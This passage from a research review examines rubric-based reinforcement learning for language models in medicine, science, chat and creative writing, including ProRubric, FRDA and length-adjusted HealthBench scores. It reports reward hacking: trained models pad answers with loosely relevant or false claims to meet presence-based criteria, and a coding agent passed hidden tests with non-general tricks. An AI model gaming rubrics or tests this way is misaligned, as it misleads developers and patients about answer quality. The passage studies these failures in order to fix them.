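Mahmoud and colleagues then examined the medical model trained with the strong judge, the run with the smallest judge error. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

Both ways of judging produced a clear majority winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, judging with the rubric favored the trained model, while judging without it favored the base model. The result didn't depend on any single panel member, since each of the three preferred the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

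The rubric-free judges also rated five separate qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness, which the rubrics mostly reward, was the only quality that improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or very roughly from 350 to 950 words. The base model's answers had been fairly concise, so conciseness declined during training.

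Quality declined less with a better judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge thus removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The science model trained with the strong judge came closest to matching the base model, but still won only 37.6% of their comparisons. The remaining decline is hard to attribute to the judge.

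The same medical model declined less on HealthBench's conversations. Its overall rating dropped by 0.24, conciseness by 1.38 and factual correctness by 0.42, and the rubric-free judges preferred the base model in 407 of 718 clear cases, or 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors. But the rubrics can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges never saw them and the model had not trained on them. The difference must come from the conversations themselves. The model's answers to them grew to 1.7 times their length before training, compared with 2.8 times on the original medical prompts.

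### How much weight the ratings can bear

"Rubric-free" is a slightly misleading name, because the judges did have a short list. Their instructions were to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, to pay special attention to false claims, and to rank a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. This training tends to produce long answers with several mistakes. Some instruction about length was reasonable, since without one AI judges often favor longer answers, and the judges could weigh the five qualities as they liked. But a plainer question might have given a narrower margin than 78.4%.

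A more serious gap is that the experts labeled only individual criteria and did not compare whole answers. The study therefore has good evidence that the panel can tell whether an answer mentions a drug interaction, but no evidence from physicians about which of two answers they would rather give a patient. The swing in the verdicts is too large to attribute to noise, but any estimate of how bad the trained model's answers are in practice depends on trusting three language models.

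The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims. The rating scale counts errors, so an answer with one or two false claims gets a 5 and one with three or four gets a 3. An answer nearly three times as long will usually contain more false claims even if each claim is as reliable as before. When the trained model met more of the presence-based criteria on a given prompt, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not (−0.01). The training seems to have made the model say more at about the same rate of error, though the extra false claims could still harm a patient who acts on them.

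### Why the rubrics reward additions

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in what the rubrics leave out. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one requires. This is where the 90.2% share for presence-based criteria comes from, measured by weight. The breakdown shows where the trained model found its points:

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
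|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several items of a kind, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A certain style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Any mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correct content throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

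The imbalance arises because a person or model writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer contains, but can't list every way an answer might mislead, digress, exaggerate or bury its main point. The writer therefore includes only a few of these faults, or none.

The policy produces its answer without seeing the list. Suppose one more sentence has a 5% chance of matching some criterion and a 20% chance of being false. If the list only rewards presence, adding the sentence raises the expected score, because it might match a criterion and loses no points if it is false. The highest-scoring strategy is then to include everything that could plausibly be on the list, which is roughly how the trained model behaves. At the end of training it still met only 42.5% of the presence-based criteria, so there was still much it could add.

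Disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the rubric-free rating for safety fell slightly. Advice to consult a doctor suits almost any medical prompt and takes no medical knowledge. Specific statements, which do require that knowledge, carried six times as much weight as disclaimers but gained only about a third as much.

All this is consistent with the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish it. The main statistical evidence is that answers to a given prompt got longer as they met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), while absence-based criteria showed no such relationship. Comparing each prompt only with itself was sensible, because answers to difficult prompts meet fewer criteria and contain more errors, and pooling all the prompts had hidden the pattern. But the comparison is across checkpoints of a single training run, during which length and presence-based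 scores both rose, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

A proper test would repeat the training with one change to the rubrics, such as giving absence-based criteria half the weight, and see whether the decline goes away. Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step. They trained each configuration only once, for lack of computing power, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between identical runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline more to the adding up of points than to the missing criteria, and these four runs don't rule that out. A reward for precision, like the one in *Eat Your Precision*, would address the missing penalty more directly.

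### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models over every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no judge at all, and arrived at what they call the self-internalization gap. The idea is to compare how the policy writes when it can read the rubric with how it writes when it can't. At each checkpoint:

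1. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. They compute how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
3. They take the rubric away and compute the same average for the same answers, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. They subtract the first average from the second and take the mean over all the answers:

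$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

The result is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric in view is more probable when the rubric is in view. If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4, and a typical token of the answer is about two thirds as probable once the rubric is gone. As the gap closes toward zero, the policy has come to write unprompted much as it would with the list in front of it. (With its sign reversed, the gap is an estimate per token of the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalties for drift use.)

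This works because following a visible rubric is much easier than guessing a hidden one. The panel scored the untrained model 0.25 on the medical rubrics when it could not see them and 0.75 when it could. Training with the weak judge never raised the model's score above 0.38 when it could not see the rubric. Answers written with the rubric in view scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout that run, so they were a steady target for the comparison.

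In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250, while the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training. For the two larger models, the gap peaked at the same step as the panel's score or 75 steps before it. A developer who stopped at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, on a scale of 100, compared with the best possible stopping point. One who relied on the weak judge's reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. These losses are small, so the gap is useful mainly because it takes little compute and indicates when further training stops improving the panel's score.

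The gap can miss declines in qualities the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing through the last checkpoint, which looks like steady improvement, but the final model lost to the base model in rubric-free judging. This can happen because the target in step 1 is whatever the policy writes when it tries to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric has no criterion about length or irrelevant material, the target can be long and rambling too. The gap can show that a policy has stopped making real progress on the listed criteria, but to check an unlisted quality, someone still has to compare the policy's answers with the base model's without using the rubric.

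### Length penalties in health evaluations

The bias toward long answers affects tests as well as training. On HealthBench, a longer answer has more chances to earn points, even if the model wasn't trained on rubrics. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, adjusted HealthBench scores for length in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). It explained that unnecessarily long responses can be less useful to patients and clinicians, and that a developer could use length to raise scores without improving the model.

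To set the size of the penalty, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. The effect on OpenAI's own models was considerable:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
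|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the five and the lowest adjusted one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model's answers average 1,760 characters on the same test and score 56.9 raw and 58.3 adjusted. Raw scores alone would suggest that OpenAI's models had become worse at health questions since GPT-5.1.

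On HealthBench, the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge went from 21.2 to 30.8 while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The same correction of 2.99 points per 500 characters would lower the scores to about 20.8 and 22.2, reducing the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. This calculation is rough because OpenAI estimated the penalty on much stronger models, for which extra length may add points at a different rate. But it suggests that most of the improvement could have come from writing longer answers.

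OpenAI now regards HealthBench as close to its noise ceiling for frontier models and recommends HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. HealthBench Professional has a length penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark for inclusive healthcare from other researchers, also reports the length-adjusted HealthBench Professional score.

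A length penalty corrects for only one unlisted quality, and does so crudely. It treats answers of equal length the same, so only the rubric can distinguish an answer padded with false claims from one full of useful detail. The penalty is also linear, so on HealthBench a 500-character answer gains about 9 points whatever it contains. That is tolerable in an evaluation, where models can't adapt to the formula. In a training reward, it could push a model toward answers that are too short, much as constraint checks did with the one-word reply "config".

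## Missing criteria or additive scoring: which does the damage

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that medical answers get worse because the rubrics leave too much out, above all penalties for padding and false claims. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision, as in the carbon monoxide example. If criteria are missing, someone has to think of them and write them down, but if the sum is at fault, developers can keep their existing lists and change only how they combine the verdicts.

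### Coverage and appropriateness

The paper behind the additive explanation trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, using GRPO and the usual weighted sum. It ran each main configuration with three random seeds.

They scored the results on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on 34 consensus criteria, also written by physicians, that recur across many conversations. These measure whether an answer gets the decision right for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62 on a balanced F1 scale, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

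Training the 4B model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the team repeated the 4B runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Given the test message "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, including one against a referral so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

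Developers can therefore detect a decline that the usual score misses by using held-out criteria, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. The consensus criteria revealed the decline because they measure something different from the training rubrics, not just because the model hadn't seen them. The coverage criteria were also new to the model, whose training rubrics came from RubricHub, but coverage rose. By weight, 76.1% of HealthBench's ordinary criteria are presence-based, much like the training rubrics.

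Software developers do the same with hidden tests. *SpecBench* (2026) lets coding agents see tests of individual features, then scores their programs on hidden tests of uses that the specification implies. Stronger models have a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores, but even the strongest have one. Hidden tests can miss shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a trick that would not work in general.

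### The value of meeting one more criterion

The case against the sum starts from what a criterion is worth to a model in training. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$, and $w_i$ its weight. Under additive scoring with positive weights, the expected reward is $\sum_i w_ip_i/\sum_i w_i$, so a small improvement on criterion $i$ is worth

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

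This value does not depend on how hard the criterion is or on anything else in the answer.

Conjunctive scoring sorts the criteria into groups. A group $G$ earns its combined weight $W_G$ only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $W$ be the total weight of the rubric, and assume that success on one criterion is independent of success on the others. A small improvement on criterion $i$ in group $G$ is then worth

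$$\frac{W_G}{W}\prod_{j\in G,\;j\neq i}p_j .$$

The value of a criterion now depends on how likely the answer is to meet the rest of its group. Take an invented rubric with ten criteria of equal weight, three of which form a group about urgency:

| Criterion | Current probability | Value of raising it by 0.1, additive | Value of raising it by 0.1, conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision about urgency | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
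| List of warning signs | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Reminder to drink water | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0036 |

Under the sum, all three improvements are worth the same. In the group, improving the decision is worth about three times as much as improving either of the others, because the decision is the most likely to be missing. Once the model always includes the warning signs and the reminder, the same improvement in the decision is worth 0.030. This rule works poorly when $p_i$ for the hard criterion is close to zero, because improving anything else in the group is then worth little and most answers get the same reward.

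The team's method, ProRubric, applies this idea to existing lists. Before training, a language model sorts each list, typically 20 to 30 criteria, into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which states a condition that makes an answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. The judge then gives the answer one yes-or-no verdict per paragraph, and the points from the groups are still added together.

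In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original list has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four weighted groups: recognizing the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the group about causes if it gives only harmless explanations or states a definite diagnosis.

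Failure clauses can add content that the original list lacked, such as a penalty for an unnecessary high-risk test, so ProRubric doesn't test the scoring rule alone. In the car accident example, though, none of the four clauses penalizes padding, and most penalize leaving something out, such as a CT scan or a closing summary.

### A test before training

The team also checked the incentives without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They did this for the weighted sum and for three alternatives: the same criteria grouped with their wording unchanged, the same list with one overall mark from the judge, and ProRubric.

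| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Same list, one overall mark | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase should not change the score, so differences of about one point are noise. The sum, unlike grouping, rewards bare mentions, which fits the theory. But deleting the key advice barely lowers the score under any of the four rules, which fits poorly with an explanation based on a missed decision. The formula suggests that if an answer already fails something else in the group, losing the key advice lowers its score no further. Grouping seems to help mainly by removing the reward for loose fragments, and much less by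 increasing the penalty for missing the decisive criterion.

A model can still add real content that nobody asked for. On 35 medical cases where the team controlled for the amount added, appending such content raised the additive reward by 41.4 points and the ProRubric reward by 48.8. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric still average 9,800 characters, more than three times the length of the untrained model's.

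### Retraining with one change at a time

Next came the training runs. The shares in the table are fractions of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the standard run lost.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Share of loss recovered | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | – | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | – | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 4% | 30.4 | 6,800 |
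| Sum, critical criteria at triple weight | 25.3 | none | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strongest KL penalty | 49.3 | 83% | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 29% | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 32% | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same list, one overall mark | 36.7 | 38% | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 38% | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 39% | 33.5 | 9,600 |
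| ProRubric plus the appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 61% | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't rule out length as a factor. But ProRubric's answers were longer than these and scored almost ten points higher, so length alone can't explain the result.

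To check the grader, the team had GPT-5.6-luna score the same answers. It was much stricter, giving the untrained model 33.7, but it ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (a rank correlation of 0.84). The loss was only 8.2 points when Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, graded the answers. Doubao-mini supplied the training reward throughout, so the experiment can't show how much a better training judge would have helped, though it might have helped a good deal. Criteria that Doubao-lite passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed or would not credit made up 27.5% of all physician criteria for the untrained model's answers and about 45% after training.

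Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning raised appropriateness instead, to 66.3. The team trained the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The prompts and rubrics are therefore not harmful in themselves. However, choosing the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric score much less strongly than hundreds of rounds of training against the same kind of score.

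On its own, a KL penalty for drifting from the base model helped only when it was strong. At coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01, appropriateness stayed at 25.8 and 27.9 while coverage fell. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's, and the team concludes that the penalty works by stopping the model from learning. The penalty did better when combined with ProRubric, reaching 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage at a coefficient of 0.01, with answers of 4,900 characters.

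Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria did not improve appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking the judge for one overall score recovered nearly 40%. Coverage rose in both cases, so the gain did not come from learning less.

### How much each explanation accounts for

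The team also added a single criterion to the ordinary sum, requiring that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from regrouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought the total recovered to 17.1 points, close to the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that missing criteria and additive scoring are largely distinct problems.

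Both figures need to be interpreted with care. The added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, so training on it is close to training on the test. It also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Regrouping changes more than the arithmetic, because the judge gives one verdict on several criteria together, which may make it stricter. An overall mark leaves even more room for the judge's own standards. In the edit test, the overall mark fell by 4.5 points for a needless test, while the summed score from the same list did not fall. Some of the recovery that the team credits to aggregation may therefore come from the judge applying criteria missing from the list.

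The team attributes the remaining gap to the points that still add up across groups. The single-group run is evidence against this, because it had no other groups to compensate with but still scored 36.9 on appropriateness, the same as ordinary ProRubric. In about two thirds of its batches, all the answers earned the same reward, so the learning signal was weak, but a weak signal should have kept the model closer to where it started. Failure clauses don't explain much either, since removing the explicit ones lowered the score by 2.3 points, about as much as results vary between seeds.

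By DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades, additive scoring explains roughly a third of the medical decline and the missing criterion somewhat less. The difference is larger by GPT-5.6-luna's grades, where regrouping recovers 41% of the loss and adding the criterion recovers 19%. By either judge, more than a third of the decline remains even with both changes. Errors by the training judge and other gaps in the lists could plausibly explain part of what remains.

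Ryu and colleagues tested the missing-criteria explanation more directly. They added two general criteria to every medical rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and one requiring that every claim be correct. With ordinary additive scoring, the trained model's win rate against its base model rose from 3.1% to 4.3% on RubricHub prompts and from 7.1% to 18.5% on HealthBench. Raising the weights of absence-based criteria gave win rates of 8.5% and 6.3%, respectively. Adding the missing quality to the list was not enough. One likely reason is that a long answer almost never satisfies "every part is needed", so every answer in a group fails and the criterion has no influence on training.

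Adding scores together can protect a quality if the reward measures it finely enough and gives it a lot of weight, as another of their runs shows. They graded each sentence for necessity and correctness, and averaged the share of good sentences with rubric coverage. A plain average also lets one score make up for the other, but the share of good sentences still ended at 55.3%, compared with 25.5% under the standard reward. Coverage was lower, at 26.2% instead of 35.7%.

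The relative importance of the two explanations also differs by subject. The ProRubric team graded other domains on four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition. Appropriateness fell by 7.1 points in dialogue and 11.2 in science, but rose in writing. In dialogue, one run that grouped the original criteria returned the score to its level before training. In science, grouping the criteria, giving overall marks and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a whole derivation, which a brief mention can't satisfy, so the incentive to mention things matters less there.

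It is less clear whether the answers in these domains are worse overall. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both chose the trained model's dialogue answers more often. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna mostly chose the untrained model's.

Several other groups object to additive scoring on similar grounds. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how criteria depend on each other to adjust the credit for each one. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model from exam scoring that treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality. Their method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points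 over standard GRPO on hard criteria in medicine and science, where the argument about easy points predicts the largest benefit.

The simplest conjunctive rule rewards an answer only if it meets every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tested this rule by training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The model scored 58.1 on average with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 with a reward for the share of criteria met. The benchmark also gives credit only for meeting every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward. Even so, rewarding the share did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 against 56.4.

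### Listed qualities that declined anyway

A quality can also decline even when it is on the list. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts from RubricHub. GPT-5.4 sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. Total reward kept rising during training, but the communication style score stalled. Conciseness criteria made up a third of that dimension's weight, and their score fell steadily.

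Missing criteria can't explain this, since the rubrics did ask for brevity. Extra content earned more points on other criteria than it lost on conciseness. The harm was mild, however, as the win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0, a test of open-ended requests, peaked at 70.8 and averaged 67.4 over the last third of training, still above the untrained model's 61.8.

The remedy that Xia and colleagues propose, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), makes answers compete separately in each dimension:

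1. For every answer $i$, the software computes a score $r_{i,d}$ in each dimension $d$ that the prompt's rubric covers.
2. It compares that score with those of the other answers to the same prompt, $\hat A_{i,d}=(r_{i,d}-\mu_d)/\sigma_d$, where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the group's mean and standard deviation in that dimension.
3. It averages these values with equal weight for each dimension, then standardizes the result within the group to get the final advantage.

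Suppose helpfulness has 80% of the weight, and style and accuracy have 10% each. A long answer scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively, and a short one scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. The long answer has the higher weighted sum, 0.81 to 0.71. But under FRDA, training makes the short answer more common because it wins on two of the three dimensions.

| Test (average over steps 400–600) | Untrained model | Standard rubric reward | FRDA |
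|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 61.75 | 67.41 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA | 60.65 | 79.56 | 83.16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.36 | 40.71 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.68 |

FRDA also beat *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which hides random criteria during training, on every test except HealthBench, where they were about level. The total rubric reward rose as fast as before, so FRDA did not just slow the training down. It slowed the loss of conciseness but did not stop it. At step 600, chat answers averaged 4,496 in length with FRDA and 5,180 with the standard reward, and both were still getting longer.

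The large gain on GPQA Diamond is somewhat uncertain because the test has only 198 questions and Xia and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs. In the ProRubric experiments, the difference between two rewards on this test ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points depending on the seed.

When the team averaged the raw dimension scores with equal weights but without standardizing them (step 2), the Arena-Hard average fell to 64.76, below the standard reward's, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the result. But if answers barely differ in some dimension, standardizing divides by a small $\sigma_d$, which turns a judge's chance errors into large differences.

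Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found a related problem with individual criteria. When a judge gives each criterion a confidence score instead of a yes or no, the criteria on which it separates good from bad answers more sharply have more influence, even at equal weights. Rescaling the scores to equalize that influence reduced the share of answer groups ranked in perfect order from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because it magnified the noise in weakly separated criteria.

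### Filling gaps with a preference model

FRDA can't help with dimensions that the rubric leaves out, and a single prompt's rubric covers only two to five. Xia and colleagues therefore also use a reward model trained on general preferences between answers. Its score reflects many unlisted qualities, but it also reflects some that the rubric already covers, so adding it directly would count those twice.

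Their second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), keeps only the part that the rubric can't predict. If $v$ is an answer's standardized preference score and $\mathbf d$ the list of its standardized rubric dimensions, the new dimension is

$$u=\frac{v-\boldsymbol\beta^{\top}\mathbf d}{\tau},$$

where $\boldsymbol\beta$ holds the coefficients of a linear regression of $v$ on $\mathbf d$, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of what remains. If an answer has a preference score of 1.5 and its rubric dimensions predict 1.2, only the remaining 0.3 counts, after rescaling by $\tau$. The method removes overlap among the rubric dimensions in the same way, then averages everything with equal weights.

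On Arena-Hard, the preference model alone led to an average of 77.08, well above FRDA's 72.46. Adding the preference score to the ordinary rubric reward gave 78.12, including it as one more dimension in FRDA gave 78.13, and RSDC gave 79.58. Most of the improvement therefore came from the preference model. RSDC's 1.45-point gain over FRDA with the preference score could come from removing that score's overlap with the rubric or the overlap among the rubric dimensions, since RSDC removes both.

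In chat, adding a broad measure of quality helped more than rebalancing the list, which favors the missing-criteria explanation. But Arena-Hard tests which answer a judge prefers, so a preference model has an advantage there, much as the added appropriateness criterion did on the physician criteria. The team tried RSDC only on chat because it had no ready-made preference models for science and medicine.

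## Creative writing: coherence, originality and variety

Most results suggest that training against a written list doesn't harm creative writing, even though harm seems likeliest there because so much of what makes a story good is hard to write down as a criterion. The ProRubric team also trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's writing prompts, using the same weighted sum that had damaged medical answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that judges working without a rubric then almost never preferred the untrained model. Out of 300 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in none and GPT-5.6-luna in four, or 0.0% and 1.4% when ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded.

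Benchmark scores rose too. The 4B model went from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench, which includes business and academic writing as well as fiction, and from 27.9 to 35.0 on Creative Writing v3. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of about four points on each test for a 30-billion-parameter model. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. Standard rubric training raised Qwen3-4B from 56.1 to 70.9 on WritingBench, but Qwen3-14B stayed at about 65 on Creative Writing v3.

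The ProRubric team leaves open why writing improved, but two results offer clues. Merely naming a listed item in an untrained model's answer raised the medical reward by 7.3 points but the writing reward by only 1.3, which is within the noise. Imitating RubricHub's example answers, without reinforcement learning, also brought nearly the same gains (63.9 and 35.5). A small model may have had a lot of easy improvement left.

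These measures have little to do with originality, so a clichéd story can score well on all of them. The rubric-free judges were told to consider whether a response answers the request, suits the person asking, is accurate and avoids needless length. The team's four held-out criteria, on which the writing score rose by 16.0 points, are similar.

### Model judges and human readers

Language models generated RubricHub's criteria and also judged the results. If the models in both roles tend to favor the same kinds of writing, agreement between them is weak evidence that the writing improved.

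There is some evidence that models prefer machine-written text. For *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote their own versions of sections from published academic papers, and the same two models compared these with the originals. The judge preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. Model-written rubrics also ranked the models' text higher. The team then tuned the rubrics on a set of expert-written sections, and the new rubrics ranked the human text higher on papers outside that set. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model scored unlabeled stories on 11 dimensions of creativity. The model's scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11, and it favored machine-written stories.

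How often models agree with readers depends heavily on the test. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories labeled with human preferences. The best off-the-shelf judge agreed with the human choice 73% of the time, and reward models trained on such choices reached 78%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models averaged 53.9% accuracy on subjective writing preferences, barely better than guessing. But in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 89.9% of labels, close to the 91.6% agreement between people.

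A more specific worry is that training makes a model write predictably and then, as a judge, reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from each stage of training wrote stories and judged pairs written by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable. But when the judges were asked which story was better, training didn't raise any judge's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point, although the data can't rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

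When asked which story was "more creative", no trained judge could reliably distinguish a story from the same words in random order, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. All of them passed this check when asked which was "better". The ProRubric judges gave overall preferences, so this failure doesn't undermine their verdicts. Their 292 to 0 result is hard to explain by taste alone and probably reflects better writing in the ordinary sense, but it is much weaker evidence about originality.

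### Rewards that leave out writing quality

The clearest damage to creative writing comes from a reward that checks constraints and ignores the prose. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,739 writing requests, varying the reward between runs. For one reward, a model listed each request's constraints, such as length and format, and passed a piece only if it met them all. Another was a writing score from a reward model trained on 200,000 human-labeled comparisons.

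| Training reward | WritingBench (1–10) | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Constraint checks only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

WriteEval is the team's own set of 890 Chinese writing tasks. For each task, human experts picked the best answer from six leading models, and Claude 4 Opus judged whether the trained model's answer beat it. Training on constraints alone cut the number of wins from about 35 to 11. Training on the writing score alone improved the prose, but compliance fell and average length grew to over 1,400 tokens. (This run's WritingBench score is 6.35 in the paper's text and 7.05 in its table, but either is a gain.)

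One of the team's examples is a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, which had to open and close with given sentences. The model trained on the writing score wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The model trained on the average included both sentences and filled the rest with stock phrases.

RLMR's solution is to subtract a penalty $\delta$ from every piece that breaks a constraint, just large enough to put it below the group's average:

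$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

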